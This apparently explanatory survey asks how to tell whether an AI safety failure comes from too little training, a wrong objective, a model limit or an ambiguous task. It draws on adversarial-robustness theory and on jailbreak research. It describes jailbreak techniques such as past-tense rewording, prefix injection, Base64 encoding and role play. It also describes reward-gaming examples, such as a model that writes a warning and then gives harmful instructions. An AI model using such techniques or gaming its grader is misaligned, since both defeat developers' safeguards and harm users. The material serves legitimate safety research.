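# Telling Undertrained Safety Apart from a Wrong Objective or a Limit of the Model

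## Three explanations for a safety failure

An AI model fails on safety when it gives an answer or takes an action that its developers meant it to avoid. The developers may have trained it too little or toward the wrong target, or the model may be unable to learn the behavior they want. These causes need different fixes, but they can look the same from outside.

Much of the work on this question concerns language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text (pretraining). Safety training comes later. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it reproduces sample answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers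 more likely.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. They asked it for the electrical details of setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when they phrased the question as a terse engineering problem, but refused when they opened with a request to explain how to light the charge, even though they were asking for the same information.

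Perhaps o3 had seen too few dangerous requests in neutral technical language, and a few thousand more would have fixed the failure. Perhaps the reward was wrong and trained o3 to sort requests by the intent they seem to express, when the engineering version expresses no bad intent. Or the network may have been unable to pick out the dangerous question while still answering all the harmless ones that resemble it. The problem may also lie outside the model, since a licensed fireworks technician and a bomb maker could type exactly the same words.

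### Definitions

Undertraining is a failure that more safety data, data with better coverage, or more optimization would fix without a different objective or model. Coverage is how much of the range of situations met in use the safety data represent, not how many examples they contain. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports a gap in coverage. Several models that refused a direct request for dangerous instructions would often answer when asked how people used to carry out the same act. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this rewording worked for 74% of harmful requests, given 20 attempts at each. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned the model on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations, and in one such mixture the rate on other requests fell to zero. However, over-refusal, the refusal of harmless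 requests because they resemble harmful ones, rose from 3% to 22% on a set of borderline questions.

An objective-level failure occurs when training optimizes something other than what the designers want, so better optimization does not remove it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate it with an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and switches off its cameras so that it finds none. The harm persists, they write, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They place harm that occurs under the right objective in a separate category, which includes both poor data and an insufficiently expressive model.

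A capacity-level failure is one that remains even with the right objective and ample data, because the model cannot represent the safe behavior or cannot learn it through feasible training. The remedy is a different model or a better training procedure.

A task limit is a limit in the problem itself, such as an ambiguous input, that no model could overcome. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that much of the danger from AI agents (models that act through software tools) comes from task limits. Whether a command to delete an account does harm depends on what the user has authorized, and they hold that the model's input does not contain this information. They would therefore have a check outside the model compare actions with a record of permissions. Adding the permissions to the model's input, however, would change the task and might remove the limit.

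For the o3 example, Yuan and colleagues favored the objective as the explanation, and they ran a controlled test with two variants of a model that had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training. One variant learned to refuse. For the other, the reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a score for the safety of the answer itself, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer got no reward however innocent the request looked. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the second variant was safer where a legitimate-seeming request could also be used for harm, and about equally safe elsewhere. This is the pattern to expect if the objective was at fault. However, the researchers also changed the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of the reward. It does show a way around the ambiguity of the request,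 which is to grade what the answer contains, since a grader has no access to the user's intent.

### The standard split of error

Statistical learning theory has an older way of dividing up the shortfall of a trained model, which Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply to general-purpose AI. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ over the situations it will meet in use, where a higher loss means worse output. Write $f^*$ for the best function of any kind, $f_{\text{class}}$ for the best one that the chosen architecture can express, $f_{\text{data}}$ for the one in that class with the lowest loss on the finite training set, and $f_{\text{out}}$ for the one that training actually delivers. Then

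$$L(f_{\text{out}})-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(f_{\text{out}})-L(f_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{L(f_{\text{data}})-L(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{L(f_{\text{class}})-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

Estimation error comes from finite data and counts as undertraining, as does any optimization error that a longer run would remove. Approximation error is a capacity-level failure, and so is optimization error that remains after every feasible run. In that second case, the network may have weights that would produce the safe behavior, but no known procedure finds them. The task limit is $L(f^*)$ itself, which the formula subtracts at the outset. Maier and colleagues treat all three terms as nonnegative, but the optimization error can be negative, because a run that stops early can do better on new cases than the exact minimizer of the training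 loss.

The same division underlies scaling laws, fitted formulas for how loss changes with the size of a model and the amount of its data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) uses the form

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

for a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ word fragments. $E$ is the irreducible term, which stays when $N$ and $D$ go to infinity. The middle term depends only on model size, and the last covers the shortfall from a finite training run. Researchers need many runs at different sizes to fit such a curve.

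A wrong objective appears in neither formula, because $L$ is the objective that the developers chose to train on. Maier and colleagues therefore add a separate function for the developers' real goal and point out that a small error on $L$ guarantees nothing about that goal. However, a wrong objective is not always clearly separate from the other two explanations. A training set specifies the objective only where it has examples, so missing data can act like a misstated goal. In reinforcement learning, the scoring program is often also a network, a reward model trained on human judgments, with its own estimation and approximation errors. An apparent objective failure in a language model may therefore come from undertraining in its reward model.

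### Attacks and the min-max objective

People often find safety failures by looking for them. A jailbreak is a reworded or disguised prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. An adversarial example, an older idea that comes largely from image recognition, is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model err. An altered picture looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. In adversarial training, developers apply such attacks to their own training inputs and train the model to give the correct response to the altered versions.

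Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as one optimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation that raises the loss the most. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by starting at a random point in $S$, taking repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moving back into $S$ whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower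 the loss on the perturbed inputs, and the two alternate throughout training.

If the trained classifier still errs under attack, any part of the formula may be responsible. With too few samples from $\mathcal{D}$, the classifier may resist attacks on its training images but fail on new ones. If $S$ leaves out changes that real attackers make, the objective is wrong. The network may also be too small to keep the classes apart around every input. If $S$ allows changes that turn one object into another, no classifier can label both correctly. Learning theorists use questions of this kind to distinguish five possible worlds of robust learning. The attack used in testing also matters, since a weak one can make a failure look fixed.

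$S$ is much harder to specify for language models. An attacker may translate the request, put it in a story or change its tense, and nobody has a distance measure that includes all of these changes but excludes requests with a different meaning.

### An invented example

In this invented example, three models, A, B and C, each face 1,000 attacks. Each attack disguises a request that the model refuses when asked plainly. Each model answers 200 of them, an attack success rate of 20%.

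Model A's safety data contain almost no requests in rare languages, and all 200 of its failures are on such requests. Model B learned from a grader that gives full marks to any answer that opens with a warning, so B writes a warning and then gives the harmful instructions. Model C has broad data and a sound grader, but it is small and loses track of a harmful request when the attacker spreads it over a long conversation.

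The developer tries one remedy at a time and keeps over-refusal at its old level. If over-refusal could rise, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

| Cause of the 20% | Ten times the safety data | A larger model | A corrected objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: undertraining | Falls to about 3% if the new data include rare languages; stays near 20% if they repeat the old mix | May fall, say to 10%, if the larger model learns more from the same examples | No change, since the objective was already right |
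| B: objective-level failure | Stays near 20%, or rises as the model learns the trick more thoroughly | Stays near 20%, or rises | Falls to about 3% after retraining |
| C: capacity-level failure | Stays near 20% | Falls to about 3% | No change |
| Task limit, for comparison | Stays near 20% | Stays near 20% | Stays near 20% |

The starting rate is the same in every row, so it can't be used to identify the cause. Testing one remedy still leaves more than one explanation possible. If ten times the data leaves the rate at 20%, the developer can rule out only the kind of undertraining that those data would have fixed. If the rate falls after a move to a larger model, the result is consistent with both A and C.

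Model size and safety data can also substitute for each other. Suppose A needs 1,000 examples in a rare language before it refuses reliably in that language, a larger model needs 100, and the safety data contain 300. The larger model passes the test, but another 700 examples would also fix A at its current size, so by the definitions above the failure is still undertraining. A developer who tested only the larger model would wrongly conclude that A was too small.

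One remedy can also work against another. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger class of models lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error through overfitting. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) notes that, under a fixed computing budget, more accurate optimization may require using fewer examples or a simpler model.

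Real results leave the same ambiguity. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to search for training methods that would make small open models safer, and ranked the methods by benchmark score. A separate, open-ended audit then tested four of the methods for reducing deception. The harm score fell from 8.1 for a method at the bottom of the ranking to 5.4 for one in the middle, but the top method scored 5.7, no better than the middle one. The paper offers three explanations. Training for higher benchmark scores may bring no further gains in safety. The models, with fewer than seven billion weights and about half an hour of training on one processor, may be near the safest behavior they can reach. Or safety may still be improving, but too slowly for four measurements to show it. Chen and colleagues say they have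 not run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations.

The experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, varied data and objective separately in a model with two billion weights. With plain supervised fine-tuning and almost complete freedom to build data, the agents closed 4.5% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They closed 18.7% when they could add one loss term that ties the model's outputs to those of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% when they could choose any method. The plateau at 4.5% was therefore not a limit of the model. With only one run per condition, the result is a case study. "Objective" here means the loss formula. The designers' goal stayed the same throughout, so one could equally describe the low figure as the training procedure failing to find behavior that the model could represent.

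### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) first posed the question in roughly this form for language models, in *Jailbroken*. They tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' safety testing, and proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

The first explanation, "competing objectives", is that a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can force it to choose among these. In prefix injection, the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless, and a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening in ordinary text. This worked for 22% of the requests on GPT-4, against 6% when the prescribed opening was "Hello!". A prompt that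 forbade the usual words of refusal worked for 25%, and a version with the rules inverted worked for none. These contrasts are good evidence for the mechanism because the prompts in each pair differ in little else. However, prefix injection never worked on Claude v1.3.

"Mismatched generalization" means that pretraining covers far more than safety training does. Wei and colleagues wrote requests, such as one asking what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, in Base64, a standard code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the code in pretraining and gave a harmful answer in 34% of cases, and Claude v1.3 did so in 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the code.

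Competing objectives is closest to an objective-level failure, and mismatched generalization is closest to undertraining caused by poor coverage, but the match is only approximate. Designers want a model to be both helpful and safe, and enough examples of conflicts between the two goals might teach it which should take priority. Wei and colleagues class the popular role-play jailbreaks with competing objectives, yet every one of them failed on Claude v1.3, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically to refuse harmful role play. That looks like a fix for undertraining, though a crude one, since Claude also refused a harmless request in the same framing, and at least one other attack still succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

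Some attacks fit either heading. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-part account a prominent hypothesis and sets out to refine it. It classifies a harmful request posed as an educational inquiry under competing objectives. The past-tense question is a similar disguise, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed that failure with more examples. The two-part scheme has no category for capacity-level failures or task limits, and in the Base64 case the more capable model was the less safe one. Wei and colleagues could not see these models' weights or training data, and describe their confirmation as indirect. Current accounts still include both kinds of cause. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention training objectives that capture only part of what developers intend, and safeguards that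 may not carry over to inputs such as uncommon languages.

In 2023 Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not solve the problem. Their example of competing objectives was the training recipe of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. It includes terms that keep the model close to its pretrained state, so the conflict with safety is part of the objective at any model size. They expected scaling to make mismatched generalization worse, because each larger model gains abilities that safety training has not covered. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it.

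This argument was about GPT-4 and its contemporaries. It rested on a comparison of finished commercial models that differed in many ways, and no experiment varied only size. The argument is also weaker for mismatched generalization than for competing objectives, because broader safety data directly remedy missing coverage. Wei and colleagues allow for this in their introduction, saying that scaling may worsen the mismatch "if safety training is not suitably extended to broader domains".

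## Proofs that separate data limits from computational limits

In 2018, five years before *Jailbroken*, theorists studying image classifiers built artificial classification tasks simple enough to prove why robust learning fails on them.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four mutually exclusive possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples. A classifier is robust if it labels nearly every input correctly even after an attacker has moved the input by up to a fixed distance. The first possibility is that no robust classifier exists. The second is that one exists but takes too much data to find. The third is that a feasible amount of data is enough but the search is computationally intractable, meaning that every algorithm would take impossibly long. The fourth is that a practical algorithm exists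 but nobody has found it yet.

Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) pointed out a missing case in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, in which a robust classifier can exist, and may even be known, but takes too long to run. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) set out the five resulting "worlds" in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. They count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

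| World | What holds | Closest explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No robust classifier exists | Task limit | A different task |
| 2 | Robust classifiers exist, but none runs efficiently | Capacity-level failure in every practical model | Far more computation per answer |
| 3 | An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much data | Undertraining | More data |
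| 4 | The data suffice, but no efficient algorithm finds the classifier | Capacity-level failure, since feasible training cannot find it | Knowledge from outside the training data |
| 5 | An efficient learning algorithm exists, but perhaps nobody has discovered it | Capacity-level failure under current methods | A new training method |

In all five worlds, the goal of learning is robust accuracy, so none of them covers a failure caused by a wrong objective. A network trained only for ordinary accuracy has the wrong objective, which Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula is meant to correct. The last two worlds differ only in whether more research could help, and a developer whose training runs all fail can't tell which of the two they are in.

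### Whether a robust classifier exists

The case for World 1 rests on concentration of measure. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a bell-shaped probability distribution lies close to any region that contains half of it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, applied this to images. They assumed that a generator turns $d$ random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into an image, and that it is smooth: moving the random numbers by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. Any classifier divides the space of random numbers into regions, one per label. If no label covers more than half of the probability, the share of images whose label changes within a distance $\eta$ is at least

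$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

At $\eta=2L$ this comes to 83%. If images are scaled to a typical length of about $\sqrt d$, a generator with $d=10{,}000$ and $L=1$ produces images of length about 100, and a change of length 2 can alter the label of most of them. The result holds for every classifier, however it was trained, but it includes label changes where the picture has become a different object.

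Fawzi and colleagues also estimated the bound for real image collections, using a generator with 100 random inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, they found that changes of up to 10% of an image's norm could fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Changes of 0.2% were enough to fool an adversarially trained network on the same share. They suspect that the bound is loose, so the true limit on robustness may be lower, but the current estimate leaves a fiftyfold gap unexplained.

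The usual reply is that people classify images fairly robustly, with a low though nonzero error rate. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn conclude that real images probably do not come from a generator as smooth as the theorem requires. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust, then smooth, high-dimensional generators are the wrong model of natural images. Because people also label images quickly, their performance is evidence against World 2 as well. Human performance provides no such evidence for tasks that people do badly.

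A second geometric result ties robustness to ordinary accuracy. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They proved that if a classifier labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{500}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. This bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and still only 0.23 for one error in ten million. One of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the sphere was 1.25 apart.

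However, measuring a point's distance from the center solves this task robustly, as Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn note, so the task is not in World 1. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which links points within a set distance of one another and succeeds with a modest amount of data. The inner sphere's points then form one large cluster, while the outer sphere's points stay isolated. The difficulty therefore comes from the networks and how they learn.

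For the same task, Gilmer and colleagues also built a network that squares its internal values, so that its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. This network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. When it trained on a fresh supply of data, all 500 ended up in that range. When it trained on a fixed set of a million examples, most did not, although the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. More data removed this failure, so it was undertraining. The ordinary network, by contrast, stayed vulnerable after training on 50 million fresh points.

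In another run, they started the squaring network from a perfect solution and kept training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. This looks like a flaw in the objective, because the loss rewards confidence on typical points and does not directly track mistakes. But the same loss led to a perfect solution when data were unlimited, so the flaw in the objective is hard to separate from the shortage of data here.

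### How much data robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave the standard example of World 3. A coin flip sets the label $y$ to $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$, so that its typical coordinate has size 1, and $g$ is standard normal noise in each of the $d$ coordinates. The noise level is $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$.

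One labeled example $(x,y)$ is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier sets $w=yx$ and labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with $w$. When multiplied by the new input's true label, this score averages about $d$, because the agreement with $\theta$ adds up over $d$ coordinates. The score's noise has a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, which equals $c^2d$. Both grow in proportion to $d$, so if $c$ is small enough, the error stays below 1% however large $d$ is.

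The strongest attack pushes every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With one example, the weights are mostly noise and the sum is about $0.8\,\sigma d$. The attack therefore cancels the score once $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $1/\sigma$, and this threshold shrinks as the dimension grows. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack then lowers the score by at most $\varepsilon d\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$, which falls below $d$ when $n$ is on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

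No cleverer method can do much better. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta$ itself from a normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\;\bar z$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. The attacker subtracts $\hat\theta$ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. This removes everything the examples revealed about the difference between the classes, and what is left has the same distribution for both, so any classifier is reduced to guessing. The attacker can do this as long as no coordinate of $\hat\theta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, which is very likely when $n\le\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$. The argument holds for every model and every algorithm, even with unlimited computation.

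Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$, $\varepsilon=0.25$, and every coordinate of $\theta$ is $1$ or $-1$. With one training example, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so mistakes are very rare without an attack. The attack subtracts about 10,200 from the score and flips slightly more than half of the answers. With four training examples, the attack subtracts about 5,400, the standard deviation falls to about 1,350, and fewer than one answer in a thousand changes.

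Four examples were enough here, although the square root of the dimension is 100. The theorem describes how the required number of examples grows, ignoring constants, and does not give the number itself. The bounds with the constants from the published proofs are even looser. At this dimension and $\varepsilon$, the proofs guarantee success with 400 examples under a stricter limit on the noise, and their lower bound is less than one example.

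Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of a data shortage in real images too. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against attacks classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new images. They also note that a learning method might get around their lower bound if real images are less noisy than their model assumes, or if the method has useful prior information about $\theta$.

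In their other data model, the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the architecture. Each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, like a black or white pixel, and agrees with its class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples to be robust to the largest attacks that a linear classifier can withstand. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough for robustness too.

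Adding a fixed rounding layer also worked on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits. It greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy, even though the original network could have learned such a layer by itself. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many values.

A task can therefore appear to need more data with one architecture but not with another. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap without any attacker. On one task with $d$ inputs, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole input, needs a fixed number of examples, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows at least in proportion to $d$. The fully connected network can represent everything the convolutional one can, but training on the same data does not find that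 solution. More data would fix this undertraining, but so would a change of architecture, just as a larger model could for model A in the invented example.

The amount of extra data that robustness can require is also limited. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples. The proof is simplest when there is a finite list of candidate classifiers and one of them makes no errors under attack. The learner tests every candidate on every allowed perturbation of $n$ examples and keeps one that never fails. A candidate that fails on more than 1% of inputs passes all $n$ tests with probability at most $0.99^n$. With $N$ candidates, the chance that any such candidate passes is at most $N\times0.99^n$, so $n$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of $N$.

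With $2^{10{,}000}$ candidates, about 690,000 examples bring that chance below 5%. Collecting that many examples is feasible, but checking every candidate is not, because the number of candidates has more than 3,000 digits. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn extend the argument to data that a neural network could generate, where the number of examples needed grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. They take this as evidence against World 3 as an explanation for adversarial examples. The extra data may still be expensive, but the amount needed does not grow exponentially for these kinds of data.

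### When the search is the obstacle

To show that the search itself can be intractable, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn used the statistical query model, in which a learning algorithm submits a function and receives the function's average over the data, to within a small tolerance. The algorithm has no access to individual examples. Most known learning algorithms work from averages of this kind, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

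In this task, two classes differ only in a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. In every other direction, both follow the same normal distribution. In the hidden directions, each class is concentrated in narrow spikes, and the spikes of one class fall between those of the other. Each class still matches the normal distribution in its mean, variance and many higher moments. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes by a wide margin. An algorithm that queries averages over the data without knowing these directions gets almost the same answers as it would from pure noise, unless a query happens to line up with them. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices for the hidden directions, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even though a number of examples proportional to the dimension contains enough information to separate the classes.

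The task described so far is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn therefore add one coordinate that reveals the label through a small difference in its value. This makes ordinary classification trivial, but an attacker can remove the difference with a tiny change to the input, which makes the task hard again.

The hardness result covers only algorithms that work from averages. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues replaced this restriction with a cryptographic assumption. They used a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a long string of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Theirs is built on the product of two large secret primes. One class consists of the generator's output and the other of truly random bits. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart efficiently, so an efficient classifier exists with the primes built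 in. But no efficient algorithm can learn such a classifier from examples unless a standard assumption in number theory is false.

Degwekar and colleagues found a weakness in this construction. The trapdoor recognizes an intact string, but if an attacker has flipped some bits, the classifier has to try all the ways of flipping them back, which is efficient only for a small, fixed number of flips. They repaired it with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after damage. Let $F_k$ be a function that looks random to anyone without the secret key $k$. The two classes are

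$$\big(0,\ \text{Encode}(x,F_k(x))\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(1,\ \text{Encode}(x,1-F_k(x))\big)$$

for random $x$. The leading bit makes ordinary classification trivial. After the attacker erases it, a classifier that contains $k$ can still decode the message and check the last bit, even if one eighth of all bits are wrong. A learner without $k$ would have to predict $F_k$, which it cannot do efficiently. This version needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

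Degwekar and colleagues construct an example of World 2 by replacing $F_k$ with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute more accurately than by guessing. A slow classifier can still decode the message and compute the answer, so robust classification is possible in principle, but no efficient classifier can do it.

Computational limits can also hold back the attacker. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, attach a digital signature to each input and have the classifier reject any input whose signature does not match. An attacker could succeed by forging signatures, but this would take more computing time than a realistic attacker has. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that errors are hard to find rather than rare.

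Degwekar and colleagues then asked whether tasks like theirs are likely to turn up in practice. Their "win-win" theorem shows that, conversely, any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn can be used to build a one-way function. The proof applies the attacker to both classes. The two resulting distributions are far apart because a robust classifier exists, but no practical test can distinguish them because no efficient algorithm can learn to do so. Cryptographers already knew how to build one-way functions from such a pair. Tasks with certain further properties also yield a weak form of public-key encryption.

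So either someone can learn the robust classifier efficiently, or the task provides a new way to build cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification produced encryption schemes. Their "optimistic" interpretation, which would be World 5, is that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to learn it that researchers haven't found yet.

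This is a judgment about plausibility, and the theorem behind it uses a demanding definition of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker must push the accuracy of every efficiently learned classifier down to nearly chance. Degwekar and colleagues point out that this definition makes their hard examples more convincing but weakens the converse. A model that fails against 20% of attacks, and cannot efficiently be improved, would not meet the definition, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a fix for it.

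### A capacity argument from the number of weights

None of these results depends on the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved one that does. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. Suppose a model with $p$ adjustable weights is trained on $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the labels are partly random, and the model fits them so closely that it has begun to fit the randomness. Then, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit,

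$$\text{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ weights are enough to fit the data at all, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof starts with a single fixed function whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. In high dimensions such a function is nearly constant over most inputs, again because of concentration of measure. The chance that it matches $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. For a family of $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N$ times as large. A model with $p$ weights behaves like a family with $\log N\approx p$, so a fit is unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. The bound also applies to a small network made by compressing a large trained one.

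If this law is what limits a network, the failure is capacity-level, and more data would make it worse. At a fixed $p$, the bound on the Lipschitz constant rises with $n$ because the network has more random labels to fit. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, more data fixed the problem.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They guess that the effective dimension of MNIST, which has 60,000 images, is between 15 and 150, far below its 784 pixels. Under the law, a robust network would then need between 1 and 10 million weights. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion weights. Robustly trained networks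 at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they may have been too small.

The law is an incomplete explanation. It concerns the fit to the training data, and its connection to robust accuracy on new inputs is an open problem. It also doesn't apply if developers stop training before the network starts to fit the noise. The law requires inputs that concentrate as a normal distribution does, although *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends it to distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on capacity. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration requirement, but its bound is much weaker. For general bounded data, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, according to the summary in *Does Order Matter* (2026). For MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$ images and $d = 784$ pixels, that is about 1.01, which barely restricts a network.

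### From possible worlds to real tasks

Each construction proves that its world is possible, but none shows which world a real task is in. Proving that would require a precise description of the real data, which nobody has for photographs, let alone conversations. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. Garg and colleagues say the same of the concentration results, which do not yet apply to images or voice. The impossibility theorems for language models have a similar limitation, since they depend on assumptions about the model and its inputs.

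The proofs are also coarse, since they only separate polynomial from exponential growth. A developer needs to know whether ten times the data or a network twice the size would be enough. Finding out requires measurements on real networks, such as the training curves that level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

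## Proofs that language models can always be made to misbehave

Theorists have also proved results about language models directly, and people often cite them to argue that vulnerability to jailbreaks is a fundamental limit of these models. If that were true, a developer with a failure like o3's would have little reason to try more data or a better reward.

### A model as a mixture of behaviors

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a probability distribution $P$ over text and split it into two components:

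$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The component $P_-$ behaves badly and the component $P_+$ behaves well. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. The components can be thought of as different kinds of source in the training data. A scoring function rates each sentence from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good) on one behavior, such as politeness.

The theorem has three conditions. The weight $\alpha$ must be above zero. The bad component must have an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from $P_-$, each new sentence favors $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$,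 and the number of sentences it needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

Because the prompt is a sample of bad text, the bad component becomes the more probable source of the conversation as the prompt gets longer, and the model continues with more bad text.

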